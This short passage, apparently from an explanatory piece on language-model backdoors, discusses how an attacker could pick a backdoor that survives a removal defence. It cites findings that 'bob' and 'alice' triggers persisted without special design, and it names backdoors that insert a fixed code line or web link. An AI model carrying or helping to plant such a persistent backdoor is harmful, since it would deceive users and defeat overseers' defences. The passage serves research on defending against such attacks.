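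An attacker who expects such a defence can also choose a backdoor that it is unlikely to remove. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help someone design a backdoor that can only be removed by changing the model in unusual ways. Their results suggest an easier way, since "bob" and "alice" survived the removal of every other class without any special design. Many harmful backdoors would have the same form, such as one that inserts a fixed line of code or a fixed web link.
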